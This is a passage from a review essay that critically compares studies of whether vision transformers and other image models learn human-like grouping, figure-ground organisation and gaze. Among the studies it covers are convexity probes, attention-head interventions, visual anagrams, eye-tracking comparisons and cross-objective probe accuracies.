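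The researchers didn't compare the models with people, and they say they can't make strong claims about similarity to human vision. This matters most for convexity. A person who sees one curved line across a frame might not choose the convex side every time, so 73% could be well below human performance or close to it. The flat result for symmetry could also be human-like, since symmetry's role in human vision is disputed.

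### Illusions in masked autoencoders

A probe relies on human masks to define the figure. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, avoid this by looking directly at a masked autoencoder's activations. They found the directions along which the output of one selected attention head varied most. In photographs, object patches had negative values along the first direction and background patches had positive ones, so the sign could be used to label patches as figure or ground in other pictures.

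The researchers then used this method on classic demonstrations. The empty area between the notched discs of a Kanizsa triangle took on different values from its surroundings only when the discs lined up. In pictures where a convex and a concave region share a border, the convex region had the values typical of objects. Adding a margin around the picture left the assignment of figure and ground unchanged in two examples and reversed it in a third, which the researchers say agrees with human perception.

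These examples are suggestive, but there are only a few, the researchers chose the attention head, and they report no score for how often the illusion works over many pictures. The 25-model study used many more convexity pictures and found only a weak effect in MAE, with probes right 62% to 64% of the time.

Their result with a convolutional network is more important for convergence. They applied the same analysis to 1,495 PASCAL photographs with a ConvNeXt trained by masked autoencoding. Object and background locations separated clearly along the first direction in both the ConvNeXt and the transformer. So a network doesn't need self-attention to distinguish figure from ground, and two different architectures trained with a similar objective can learn the same division. But the photographs contain the usual texture and position cues, so this test doesn't show that the convolutional network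 uses Gestalt cues.

Li, Wen and colleagues also made a test, DiSRT, that measures sensitivity to the arrangement of a whole image. Each trial has one original photograph and two scrambled versions that keep its local textures, and the correct choice is the image that differs most from the other two. A model chooses by comparing its final-layer features. Thirty-two people did the same task, seeing the images for 0.8 seconds. Most models trained on labels did worse than people, while MAE did better. Fine-tuning on classification lowered the scores of models trained by masking or on captions. In one fine-tuned ConvNeXt, keeping only the strongest activations in some layers raised the score from 69.8 to 94.6.

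DiSRT probably measures more than global structure. The same texture-synthesis program makes both scrambled images, so a network could pick out the original by detecting the artefacts that the other two share. To stop human participants from simply looking for the natural photograph, the researchers mixed in trials with two originals and one scrambled image, but they don't describe a similar check for the models. Early layers of supervised transformers score almost 100%, which the researchers interpret as global sensitivity that the network later loses. But early layers probably also carry fine local detail such as synthesis artefacts. The researchers describe the link between global sensitivity and Gestalt-like behaviour as correlational.

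### The dart and the convexity head

Masked models allow a more direct test of convexity, because they have to fill in whatever the experimenter hides. In Arnold and Gröbner (2026), *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, the hidden area is the notch of a dart, a four-sided shape like an arrowhead. Stretching a string around the dart would give a triangle, which is its convex hull. If $S$ is the dart and $\mathcal{H}(S)$ its hull, the notch is

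$$M = \mathcal{H}(S) \setminus S$$

Arnold and Gröbner made 10,000 pictures of black darts (triangles with a notch in one side) on white backgrounds, varying the darts' size, position, orientation and angle at random. They hid the patches covering the notch and had BEiT predict them. BEiT usually filled the notch with black, which completes the triangle, rather than white, which preserves the dart.

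They then looked for the parts of the network responsible, using a technique called logit attribution. Every layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total for each token. At the end, BEiT scores each of its 8,192 visual tokens by the dot product of that total with a vector for the visual token. Apart from a rescaling step, the final score is therefore a sum of contributions from the individual parts of the network. For an attention head with output $o$, the contribution to a convex completion is

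$$o \cdot w_{\text{black}} - o \cdot w_{\text{white}}$$

where $w_{\text{black}}$ and $w_{\text{white}}$ are the vectors for black and white fillings. If a head's output has a dot product of 1.2 with the first and 0.9 with the second, it pushes the prediction towards the triangle by 0.3.

The running total stayed close to neutral through most of the network and tipped towards the triangle only in the last layer, with much variation between pictures. L0H9, a head in the first layer, shifted the total slightly but consistently towards the triangle, while L9H6, a head in a later layer, shifted it towards the dart.

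To check whether L0H9 matters, Arnold and Gröbner multiplied its output by 0.3 and changed nothing else. BEiT's predictions moved from nearer the triangle to nearer the dart, and in the example they show, the notch stayed open. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation. The head's own contribution is small, so it probably works mainly by influencing later layers, an idea they call the seeding hypothesis.

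Whether L0H9 represents convexity is less certain. A first-layer head works with tokens that hold only the contents and position of their own patches, so it can't have an outline of the whole dart. A simpler possibility is that it copies the colour of nearby visible patches into hidden ones, which would fill the notch with black regardless of convexity. In the setup described, the convex completion is always black and the concave one always white. A white dart on a black background would keep the shapes and reverse the colours, and a hidden area with no notch would show whether the head fills any gap.

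Arnold and Gröbner also tried several candidate heads, with factors from −2 to 2, but they report the intervention only for L0H9, so it is unclear how unusual that head's effect is. They acknowledge that they studied one architecture on synthetic shapes.

### Does the distant part of a picture matter?

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, changed distant parts of a picture while keeping everything near the hidden area the same, so copying nearby colours can't explain their results. In one experiment, they showed MAE a mirror-symmetric arrangement of dots with one dot hidden. When they moved the hidden dot's visible partner up or down by as much as 12 pixels, the dot that MAE filled in moved too. The filled-in dot became fainter when they disrupted the symmetry of the other dots or removed the partner. In another experiment, they hid one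 segment of a broken contour and rotated five distant segments. The reconstruction changed, although the two segments next to the gap were unchanged.

MAE uses symmetry to predict hidden content, even though probes found no sign that symmetry marks a region as figure. These findings are compatible because a regularity can help with prediction without determining which region is the object.

They also set local and global cues against each other. They hid one of the four arms of a cross, leaving edges on either side of the gap that could continue in a straight line. A learner that relies on the nearest edges should draw the straight line, and one that relies on the whole shape should restore the arm. Over 72 variants, the squared error of MAE's reconstruction was 0.050 against the cross with its arm and 0.225 against the straight edge, so MAE restored the arm. With a circle that has lobes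 instead of arms, the two errors were much closer, at 0.050 and 0.074.

The researchers then continued training two copies of the trained MAE, one on 100,000 natural images and the other on "texforms" of those images, which keep texture, colour and some coarse form but break up the objects. After 500 passes through the images, both copies completed the cross again.

| Further training | Error against straight edge | Error against restored arm |
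|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.050 |
| Natural images | 0.269 | 0.073 |
| Texforms | 0.007 | 0.247 |

The texform copy drew the straight edge almost perfectly but did worse on curved variants of the Kanizsa figure. It scored 0.26 and the natural-image copy 0.52 on a measure that combines how much of the true boundary a reconstruction recovers with how few false edges it adds, where 1 is a perfect boundary.

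This is one of the few experiments that changes the structure of the learner's world while holding the architecture, objective and starting point fixed. The preference for whole shapes depended on images that contain coherent objects, as we would expect if the structure of the world produces it. The experiment doesn't show how the preference first arises, because both copies had already learned from ordinary photographs. Harwood would also expect the preference to depend on the images, since he holds that learners must share an environment before they share abstractions.

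The Kanizsa test also provides no evidence about convexity as a figure-ground cue. The natural-image copy followed outlines that bend inwards as well as those that bend outwards, and the researchers say the test doesn't establish figure-ground assignment.

To find the components responsible, the researchers switched off each of the 128 attention heads in MAE's decoder, the part that predicts the pixels, one at a time. They ranked the heads by how much the reconstruction suffered. None of the 16 heads that mattered most for continuing a contour were among the 16 that mattered most for the position of Kanizsa boundaries. The researchers don't conclude that particular heads encode particular Gestalt rules, because the tasks also differ in their pictures and scores.

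### Earlier tests found much less

Biscione and Bowers tested 16 networks on line and dot patterns and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They adapted a task in which people look for the odd one out among four patterns. Suppose two patterns differ only in the position of a single dot. Adding a second dot at the same place in both gives no information by itself, but it creates pairs of dots that may point in different directions. People then find the odd pattern faster. The gain was 0.22 to 0.38 seconds for proximity, orientation and alignment along a line.

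Biscione and Bowers measured the distance between a network's internal activations for two pictures, with and without the added dot. If the network groups the dots, adding the dot should increase that distance. Convolutional networks showed this effect for all three relations, but only at the output layer. With more complex line patterns, most networks showed it for only a few of the sets, and the transformers and label-free networks matched people less well than the convolutional networks did. No network showed grouping in its early or middle layers, which fits poorly with psychologists' general assumption that grouping comes before recognition and helps with it.

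The contrast with the middle-layer probe results probably comes largely from the measurement. Biscione and Bowers compared all of a layer's activations at once, so they could have missed a grouping signal for the same reason that cosine similarity does.

Tartaglini and Lepori looked at individual attention heads instead and found sensitivity to continuity early in the network. They gradually shifted a patch on the edge of a blob until its edge lined up with the edges in the neighbouring patches. For each head, they divided the attention from the neighbouring patches to this patch by their attention to a rotated copy, which has the same pixels but breaks the line. In some heads the ratio peaked sharply where the edges lined up. Most of these heads were in the first four layers, and supervised, caption-trained and label-free models all had them. The same heads tended to respond to blobs, open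 curves and objects in ImageNet photographs. Untrained networks had no such heads beyond the first layer.

Continuity contributes only a little to the accuracy of Tartaglini and Lepori's same-object probes, which stayed far above chance on scrambled blobs. Accuracy fell from 90–99% on whole blobs to 81–87% on scrambled ones, a loss of about a seventh to a quarter of the probes' advantage over chance. This drop may overstate the effect of continuity, because the probes were trained only on whole blobs. When Tartaglini and Lepori disabled the five heads most sensitive to continuity, accuracy usually fell more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones, a result they regard as positive but preliminary.

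### Recognising an object from its fragments

People can recognise a frying pan from a few disconnected pieces of its outline. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested 50 people and 1,038 models on this ability. Participants saw a fragmented picture of an everyday object for a fifth of a second and chose one of 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. The fragments were dots or short line segments that followed the outline, and their number ranged from 12% to 100% of the maximum.

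People were right about half the time with only 35% of the fragments. According to the curves Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to the results, people reach about 83% accuracy when all the fragments are present. The models reach about 15% with their existing classifiers, and 44% if each gets a new linear classifier trained on 120 fragmented pictures. GPT-4o, a large commercial model that handles images and text, was close to human performance without such training.

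Like people, the models did better with line segments than with dots, which suggests that they benefit from the direction of the fragments. This advantage was larger in models trained on more images. Training set size also correlated strongly with overall performance (0.81), while architecture mattered relatively little. The trend supports the prediction that learners become more alike as they become more capable. It is unclear whether the extra images taught the models about contours in general or whether very large web collections contain more drawings and other simplified pictures. The researchers made the test pictures themselves and didn't publish them until they had evaluated the models, so the models can't have seen those exact pictures.

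A model that groups the fragments could still score low on this test, because it also has to name the object. A label-free model might join the pieces of the pan into one region and still have no usable link from that region to the category "pan". Research on people has the opposite gap. Pelli, Majaj and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Grouping in object recognition* that most tests of the grouping laws had measured whether people detect a compound object, not whether they can identify it.

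*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) also uses recognition, but with images in which local detail doesn't help. An image generator made sets of 16 square tiles that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects correctly. With nine categories, guessing succeeds on about one pair in 81.

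Models with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs scored very differently. A supervised transformer with 76% ImageNet accuracy named both objects in 23.6% of pairs, while a SigLIP transformer of the same size with 75% accuracy did so in 77.8%. DINOv2-Base reached 61.1%. The best models came close to human performance. BagNets, networks that can use only small areas of an image at a time, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the edges where tiles meet aren't enough to identify the objects. If the test used 72 pairs, which is consistent with all the published scores, DINOv2's score has a standard error of about six points, too small to affect the contrast with the supervised model.

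Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in one layer of DINOv2-Base at a time. When a middle layer let each patch exchange information only with patches up to two steps away, the score collapsed. When they blocked those near neighbours instead, the score barely changed. The supervised transformer with the low score depended much less on distant patches. This is good evidence that label-free training can make a network sensitive to the arrangement of a whole object, although DINOv2 needs a classifier trained on labels to name the wolf.

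DINOv2, one of the most widely used label-free models, was among the best models on the anagrams but did significantly worse than MAE and CLIP on DiSRT. Both tests are supposed to measure sensitivity to global arrangement while keeping local texture the same, yet their results for DINOv2 conflict, so a high score on either is poor evidence of human-like shape perception in general.

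## Comparing model attention with human gaze

People see fine detail only with the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, so they have to take in a scene through a series of rapid eye movements called saccades. The sequence of places where the eyes rest is called a scanpath. An eye tracker records where a viewer looks, when and for how long.

Comparing a model with human gaze tests something different from comparing it with human grouping. In Adeli and colleagues' two-dot task, participants had to keep their eyes on the central dot, so the task measured how they divided up a picture but not what they would have chosen to look at. Suppose a photograph shows a woman and two dogs on a lawn. Perfect grouping would separate the three objects from one another and from the background, but it wouldn't rank them by importance, as a viewer does by looking at the woman's face first. A system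 could also point to the face every time without any information about where the woman ends and the lawn begins.

The attention maps of DINO's class token look a lot like human attention. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) measured the resemblance in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*.

### Thirty-six networks and two sets of films

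The comparison used 36 networks, six for each combination of depth (4, 8 or 12 layers) and training method (ImageNet labels or DINO). All had 16-pixel patches and six heads per layer, and were trained on the same 1.28 million photographs for the same number of passes. Architecture and data therefore can't explain a difference between label-trained and DINO-trained networks of the same depth.

The first set of gaze recordings came from 104 people who watched a 77-second video made up of 12 short clips from television and films, each with at least one human character. Half of the viewers had autism, and each half included 27 adults and 25 children. The second set came from 63 adults, who each watched about 40 clips from a collection of 200. The clips were about 30 seconds long, with 120 from dramas and similar films, 40 from cartoons and 40 from nature documentaries.

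The researchers fed the frames to the networks one at a time. For each head, they blurred the class token's attention map slightly and took its highest point as the head's gaze position in that frame. A 12-layer network therefore produces 72 gaze paths for each video. To compare any two paths $i$ and $j$, whether from people or heads, they took the median distance over time:

$$d_{ij} = \operatorname{median}_t \lVert v_i(t) - v_j(t) \rVert$$

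Here $v_i(t)$ is the position on the screen at time $t$. The researchers then used multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into positions on a map. They built the map from the distances between people, with the typical viewer at the origin, and placed each attention head where its distances to the people fitted best. A two-dimensional map would have understated the distances by up to 9%, so they measured distances in 32 dimensions, which reduced the error to less than 1%.

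Adults without autism were closest to the origin. Yamamoto and colleagues compared them with the five closest heads of each network, and only the heads of the 12-layer DINO networks were not significantly further out (p = 0.10). The supervised networks were further out than the DINO networks in all nine pairings of depths, and their best heads were further out than adults with autism. Deeper networks came closer to people than shallow ones.

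The researchers also tested GBVS, a classical saliency model that predicts gaze from contrasts in features such as colour, orientation and motion, and it did worst of all. Three networks trained on recordings of human gaze fell among the adults without autism.

In the 12-layer DINO networks, the median head's attention became more similar to human gaze from layer 1 up to layers 8 and 9, then less similar. Most of the heads that matched gaze best were in layers 9 and 10. This fits Rawlekar and colleagues' finding that many heads in layers 8 to 10 carry object information that methods based on the final layer miss.

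The p-value of 0.10 is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons to guard against differences that arise by chance. This also makes it easier to find no difference, which is the result of interest here. If the correction covered the ten or so comparisons with adults without autism, the uncorrected p-value would be about 0.01. The best DINO heads are probably a little less typical than those adults, though more typical than the heads of any other group of networks.

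The median distance between two paths can also be small when they disagree for long stretches. If they are 10 pixels apart in six frames out of ten and 300 pixels apart in the other four, their median distance is 10. In a six-second clip of two boys talking, the adults' gaze switched between the boys four times, while the attention of the most human-like DINO heads stayed mainly on the boy on the right. Since the adults looked at him for more than half of the clip, a head that never left him would still have a small median distance. The researchers attribute the switching largely to movements of the head and mouth, which a network that receives one frame at a time can't detect.

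### Heads for faces, figures and backgrounds

Yamamoto and colleagues then took every head from the two best layers of the 8-layer and 12-layer DINO networks, 144 heads in all, and clustered them by the similarity of their attention maps, without using human gaze. A vote among 24 statistical criteria favoured three clusters.

In 24 of the heads, attention peaked at a central point of a figure, usually the main character's face. Attention in these heads was the closest to human gaze. Another 92 heads attended to whole figures, outlining them sharply and often covering every character in the scene. The remaining 28 attended to the background, including the lines where walls meet ceilings. The same division appeared in photographs of animals, including a cat, a goldfish and a beetle.

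The figure and background heads separate figure from ground without a probe, at least in ordinary pictures, where the cues from the previous section coincide. Most heads in the best layers therefore have attention maps that resemble a mask, and only one in six has a map that resembles human gaze.

The researchers measured how long the face heads stayed on faces in three of the clips, and compared this with the viewers without autism.

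| Median share of viewing time (%) | Face heads | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 42 | 43 | 26 |
| Mouth | 32 | 12 | 19 |
| Whole face | 92 | 65 | 66 |

The heads' attention to the eyes matches that of adults, but far more of it falls on the mouth. People spend about a third of their time looking at something other than a face, while almost none of the heads' attention falls outside faces. On photographs of animals, 85% of the heads' attention fell on faces.

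Yamamoto and colleagues also tested whether these heads detect only faces. They used five artificial pictures, each with one item that stands out, for example by its colour or size. The face heads' attention peaked on the odd item in all five, including a square that differed from its surroundings only in the direction of its hatching. GBVS missed that square, and the three networks trained on human gaze missed all five items. The result is promising, but it rests on five pictures and has no numerical score.

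To explain why DINO would develop face heads, the researchers counted faces in 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They found 98 with a recognisable human face and 388 with an animal whose head and face were recognisable, so nearly half contained a face of some kind. A yes-or-no feature carries the most information, one bit, when it is present half of the time. The researchers speculate that this made faces useful to DINO, which spreads its images evenly over its outputs. The arithmetic is correct, but many other properties, such as being taken outdoors, may also split the photographs roughly in half, and the argument doesn't explain why DINO would favour faces over those.

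### Selection, the centre and faces

One less interesting explanation for a match between heads and people is selection. The comparison uses the five heads in each network that came closest to people, and with 72 candidates in a 12-layer network, some will come close by luck. A 4-layer network has only 24 candidates, so selection favours deeper networks and probably explains some of the improvement with depth.

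Selection can't explain the gap between DINO and supervised training, though, because both kinds of network had the same number of heads to choose from. How closely each head matched human gaze also carried over to other films and viewers, with correlations too high to be luck. Across all heads, distances on the first video correlated with distances on the second set of clips at 0.91–0.96 for dramas, 0.88–0.95 for cartoons and 0.79–0.91 for nature films.

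A more serious concern is that people tend to look at the middle of a screen, and photographers and film-makers tend to put their subject there. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*, measured how much this inflates scores. They used recordings of people looking at 9,116 tiny photographs, most with one object in the middle. They gave each model 12 steps, and their baseline was a policy that stays at the centre throughout.

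On one standard measure of distance from human scanpaths, the centre policy scored 702, and a policy fixed on a corner scored 2,024. The researchers also trained networks to classify the photographs by choosing one small region at a time. The closest of these to human gaze scored 784, so none came closer than the centre policy.

Pan and colleagues propose a corrected score. It rescales four common measures so that the corner policy gets 0 and a perfect copy of the human scanpath gets 1. It then subtracts the centre policy's result, takes the average, and adds a bonus of up to 0.1 for human-like movement. Their best network scored 0.029. In their published figures, the four measures alone average slightly below zero for that network, so its positive score comes from the bonus.

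Yamamoto and colleagues did not include a baseline that always picks the centre of the screen. Such a baseline tends to do well on median distance, the measure they used, so it is unclear how much closer the DINO heads come to human gaze than it would. The supervised networks are a partial control, because they learned from the same centred photographs and still did worse. In two example frames, the 12-layer DINO heads also attended to the same face as viewers, a woman on the left in one and a boy on the right in the other. The match can't be entirely due to the centre, but a centre baseline would take very little computation and would show how much of it is.

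The tendency to look near the centre of an image may also be partly specific to humans. According to the conference abstract *Free-viewing biases for complex scenes in macaques and humans*, 103 people who freely viewed 200 natural scenes looked mostly near the centre, while eight monkeys had a weaker bias. If a model's attention also favoured the centre, its agreement with people would be poor evidence of an abstraction that many different learners share.

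A last concern is that the DINO heads and human viewers seem to share mostly a preference for faces. Every clip in the first video has human characters. In the second set, the DINO heads resembled viewers on dramas, less so on cartoons, and least on nature films, where GBVS moved closer to human gaze. The networks trained on human gaze resembled viewers on all three kinds of film, so gaze on nature films is predictable, but the DINO heads don't match it as well.

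### Is self-attention a kind of attention?

The comparison assumes that self-attention has something in common with human attention. *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (Mehrani and Tsotsos, 2023) argues that it doesn't.

Mehrani and Tsotsos give two reasons to distinguish self-attention in vision transformers from human attention. First, they argue that the self-attention formula shifts each token, at every layer, towards the tokens it already resembles, which sorts the image into groups of similar tokens. They identify this with relaxation labelling, a technique from the 1970s in which each part of an image adjusts its interpretation to fit those of its neighbours. Second, a vision transformer passes information only from the first layer to the last, whereas human attention also depends on feedback from goals and expectations. Someone searching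 a room for their keys looks in different places from someone admiring it, but a vision transformer with fixed weights produces the same attention map for the same picture every time.

They tested five families of transformer. In one experiment, each picture had four rows of small figures, with alternate rows differing in a single feature such as hue or size. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the average values that the attention step assigns to the two sets, the grouping index is

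$$GI = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}$$

Averages of 0.6 and 0.3 would give an index of 0.33, and equal averages would give 0. The index was clearly above zero in nearly all layers of all the models, so self-attention treats similar figures alike. In deeper layers, however, the model described in most detail increasingly mixed figures with background.

The other experiment used pictures in which one item differs from the rest. People notice such an item almost at once. Mehrani and Tsotsos searched each attention map from its highest point downwards and counted the steps needed to reach the odd item. For most models, this search did no better than chance. On natural photographs, nearly all the models gave the odd object less weight than the ordinary ones around it.

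This result seems to contradict the DINO face heads' success on five pictures, but the experiments measured different things. Mehrani and Tsotsos removed the class token from their analysis, averaged the output of the attention step over all its channels, and tested no DINO model. If only one head in six picks out a focal point, as Yamamoto and colleagues found even in the best layers, an average over all heads would hide it. Settling the question would require running individual DINO heads on the full set of odd-one-out pictures.

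Yamamoto and colleagues respond to the point about feedback by noting that the class token sends a query to every patch and receives a weighted sum in return, which they regard as a local form of top-down attention. The comparison is weak because this exchange takes place within one layer and has no goal that could vary. Mehrani and Tsotsos seem right about this part of the analogy. People have to direct their gaze because the rest of the scene is blurred, whereas a transformer processes every patch at the same resolution and has a "gaze" only because researchers chose to mark the highest point of a map.

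Their positive claim, that self-attention groups things, would help explain why patches of one object have high affinity, but it may not hold throughout the network. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) analysed the matrices that match queries to keys and found that in many models, especially those trained to classify, attention to similar tokens is more typical of the early layers. They also note that attending to dissimilar tokens can supply useful context.

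The gaze result for the original DINO may not extend to its successors. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) compares average attention maps and finds stray artefacts in CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised model. In a model with these artefacts, the highest point of the map could fall on an arbitrary patch. A version of DINOv2 with extra tokens, added to absorb the artefacts, has cleaner maps.

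### Using attention to choose where to look

The class token's attention weights can be tested for their usefulness in classifying images. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, used DINO's attention to choose which parts of a photograph a classifier would receive. They took each patch's highest attention value across the heads of the last layer and revealed a square of 3 × 3 patches around the peak. They then excluded that area and moved to the next peak, up to ten times. After each step, DINO processed only the visible patches, and a classifier trained on its features named the object.

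Accuracy rose faster with attention-guided squares than with randomly placed ones, even though the guided squares overlapped more and so revealed less of the image. Fewer than half the pixels were enough to reach most of the full-image accuracy.

The researchers then replaced DINO's map with one from UNISAL, a network trained to predict human gaze, and with one from GBVS. On 10,000 photographs, DINO's choices gave about 5% higher accuracy than either at every step. To rule out that DINO's choices work well only for DINO itself, they also gave ResNet-50, a convolutional network, single crops covering 2.1% of the image. DINO's crops again gave the highest accuracy, followed by UNISAL's. Both gave higher accuracy than a crop from the centre of the image, but GBVS's crops did not.

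The eye-tracking study lacks a centre baseline like this one, though this one serves a different purpose. The comparison shows that DINO's peak carries information about the object beyond what looking at the image centre would give. But Dallain and colleagues note that UNISAL predicts human gaze better than DINO does, so the more human-like map was less useful for classification. They conclude that DINO's partial overlap with human gaze does not explain why its choices are good.

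The comparison favours DINO in some respects. DINO was trained on ImageNet, the source of the test photographs, whereas UNISAL used ImageNet only to pretrain part of its network. DINO's peaks were also further apart, so they revealed more of each picture. The researchers also took the highest value from any head, which mixed the few heads that resemble gaze with the many that cover whole figures.

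Human-like gaze and good recognition also don't always go together in networks that actually look at one region at a time. The most accurate network in Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi's tests (65.3%) had a corrected gaze score of 0.006, while the one with the best gaze score was 58.5% accurate. *EVA* (2026), by the same researchers, calls this an "alignment tax", although their full design improves on most earlier networks of this kind in both respects. The networks are small and the photographs tiny, so these results are weak evidence about large models. But they suggest that the predicted convergence of more capable learners may not extend to where they look.

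### Gaze and shared concepts

Gaze adds evidence that masks and same-object judgements can't provide. Finding the face heads didn't require a probe trained on human outlines. Heads that pick out the faces of people, fish and beetles must rely on something more general than skin colour or the shape of a human eye. This suggests that a face, as a part of an animal, is one of the summaries a learner can find in unlabelled photographs.

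The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which summaries learners have, while gaze depends on which of those summaries a viewer finds important at the moment. The theory of natural latents doesn't predict what a viewer will find important. A vet and a child may look at the same spot on a dog and understand it very differently.

In a clearer case from the eye-tracking data, the gaze of adults with autism differed more from the typical viewer's than the attention of the best DINO heads did. In the example frames, these adults' gaze was also spread more widely over the scene. Yet DINO's concept of a person is obviously no closer to that of the other adults than the autistic adults' concept is. If gaze can differ that much between people who share their concepts, we can learn little about a network's concepts from its distance from human gaze. We therefore can't infer from the supervised networks'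 poor match with human gaze that they lack the concept of an object, or from DINO's good match that it has ours.

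## Comparing models trained with different objectives

Most of the evidence for label-free object grouping comes from the DINO family, and DINO's training could explain it. Two crops of one photograph often show different parts of the same dog, so training a network to match them encourages it to represent those parts similarly. If that were the whole explanation, training a network to fill in missing pixels or classify photographs would encourage the same grouping much less. If objects are a natural way to summarise photographs, all of these networks should learn to group patches by object. Agreement between models with different training objectives is therefore better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than the success of any one model.

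Similar reasoning applies to training data. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) points out that models trained on the same data may agree only because they have learned the same quirks of that data. Agreement between models trained on different photographs is stronger evidence for natural abstractions, and agreement between a vision model and a language model is stronger still.

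### What two models can agree on

Two models can hold the same information, arrange it in the same geometry, or compute it by the same mechanism. A match in one of these respects does not guarantee a match in the others.

Suppose a patch token consists of two numbers, one positive for dog and negative for grass, the other positive for sunlight and negative for shade. Model A stores the dog number at size 3 and the light number at size 1, so a sunlit dog patch is (3, 1). Model B does the reverse, so the same patch is (1, 3). A probe that checks the sign of the dog number separates dog from grass in both models. But in model A, a sunlit dog patch has an affinity of 0.8 with a shaded dog patch and −0.8 with a sunlit grass patch, and in model B these two values swap. Clustering model B's tokens would therefore divide the picture into light and shadow, even though B has the same information about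 the dog as A.

Models with the same geometry could still compute it differently, for example one by comparing textures and another by following outlines. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) studies when the same behaviour implies the same inner structure. A machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 needs only two internal states but can also run on four, and merging pairs of those four states gives the smaller machine. Cifuentes proves that, in general, machines with the same behaviour may have no such mapping between them, not even an approximate one. For two more restricted kinds of machine, however, similar behaviour does imply similar minimal structure, with an error that grows in proportion to the difference in behaviour. Vision transformers may or may not resemble these restricted kinds.

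In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained a probe on one language model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then applied the probe to other language models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. So the models shared some information about correctness but mostly didn't use it to produce their answers, at least not in that form. However, the probe's advantage was only about three percentage points, and the models may have used related information that it missed.

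### Three studies side by side

Three studies have tested how much information about objects a probe can extract from models trained with different objectives. Adeli and colleagues used a readout that predicts whether two dots are on the same object, and Li and colleagues used a quadratic probe on pairs of patches. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* used a linear probe that labels single patches as object or background. The table gives accuracy on photographs in per cent.

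| Model | Same-object readout | Pairwise probe | Figure-ground probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 91.9 | not tested | 95.8–98.2 |
| DINOv2 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 96.8 |
| DINO | 76.5 | not tested | 97.5 |
| MAE | 80.7 | 76.3 | 98.1 |
| CLIP | not tested | 82.9 | 95.8–98.2 |
| Supervised | 70.6 and 72.2 | 84.2 | 98.2 |
| Rule that ignores the image | 50 | 72.6 | 79.8 |

For DINOv3 and CLIP, the last column gives the range that covers all 25 models in that study. The readout column is for Base-size transformers and the pairwise column is for Large ones. The exact figures in the last column are for Large models, except the figure for the original DINO, which is for a Base model. Of the two supervised networks in the first column, the better one trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset, before training on ImageNet.

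Every model beats the rule that ignores the image, so all of these training objectives produce some decodable information about objects. But the ranking of the models changes from column to column. Supervised training ranks last in the first column, second in the next and first in the final column. DINOv2 does very well on both same-object tests but has the lowest exact score on the figure-ground test.

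Raw accuracies are hard to compare because the rules in the bottom row differ so much. One remedy is to calculate the share of the rule's errors that each model removes. The pairwise rule is wrong on 27.4% of pairs and the supervised network on 15.8%, so the network removes 42% of the errors. The supervised networks remove about the same share on the readout test, 41% and 44%. DINOv2 removes 64% on the pairwise test and 78% on the readout test. MAE's results differ the most between the two tests, at 14% on the pairwise test and 61% on the readout test.

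The figure-ground test says little about which objective is best, because only 2.4 points separate the best of the 25 models from the worst.

### Three numbers that changed owners

The pairwise column changed between versions of the paper by Li and colleagues, which affects how much weight explanations of it deserve. The first version gave accuracies of 84.2% for CLIP, 82.9% for MAE and 76.3% for the supervised network. The second version reassigns the same three numbers, giving 84.2% to the supervised network, 82.9% to CLIP and 76.3% to MAE. The model with the weakest sign of object binding thus changed from the supervised network to MAE.

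The two versions ranked the models in opposite orders, and each came with a plausible explanation of its results. In the second, Li and colleagues suggest that ImageNet labels give a network useful signals about the identity of objects, even though each label covers only the main object in a photograph. They suggest that captions help because a phrase like "the red car" refers to all the patches of the car together.

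It is easy to construct such explanations for almost any result. One could argue that masked image modelling should encourage object grouping, because a visible part of a dog helps to predict a hidden part, or that it shouldn't, because the texture of the nearest visible patch often predicts the hidden part equally well. Agreement between studies doesn't necessarily show that a result is right either. Adeli and colleagues rank MAE above the supervised transformers, so a reader who compared their results with the first version would have thought that two independent studies confirmed the same order.

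The models in the table differ in objective, data, training length and, in some cases, patch size, so explanations that appeal to the training objective deserve little weight until someone varies the objective and holds the rest fixed. The eye-tracking comparison of 36 networks did this, using the same architecture and photographs for both DINO and supervised training, but it measured gaze rather than object discovery.

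### Why the rankings differ

Differences between the tests are a safer explanation, because researchers can check them directly. One difference is the choice of layer. Adeli and colleagues used tokens only from the last layer, whereas Li and colleagues reported the best layer of each model. That layer was 78% of the way through DINOv2-Large, 65% through CLIP and only 39% through the supervised network. Testing the last layer therefore puts the supervised network at a disadvantage, and its gap to DINOv2 is wider in that test. This also fits the finding that retraining just the last block of a supervised network on DINOv3's affinities made its grouping much more human-like.

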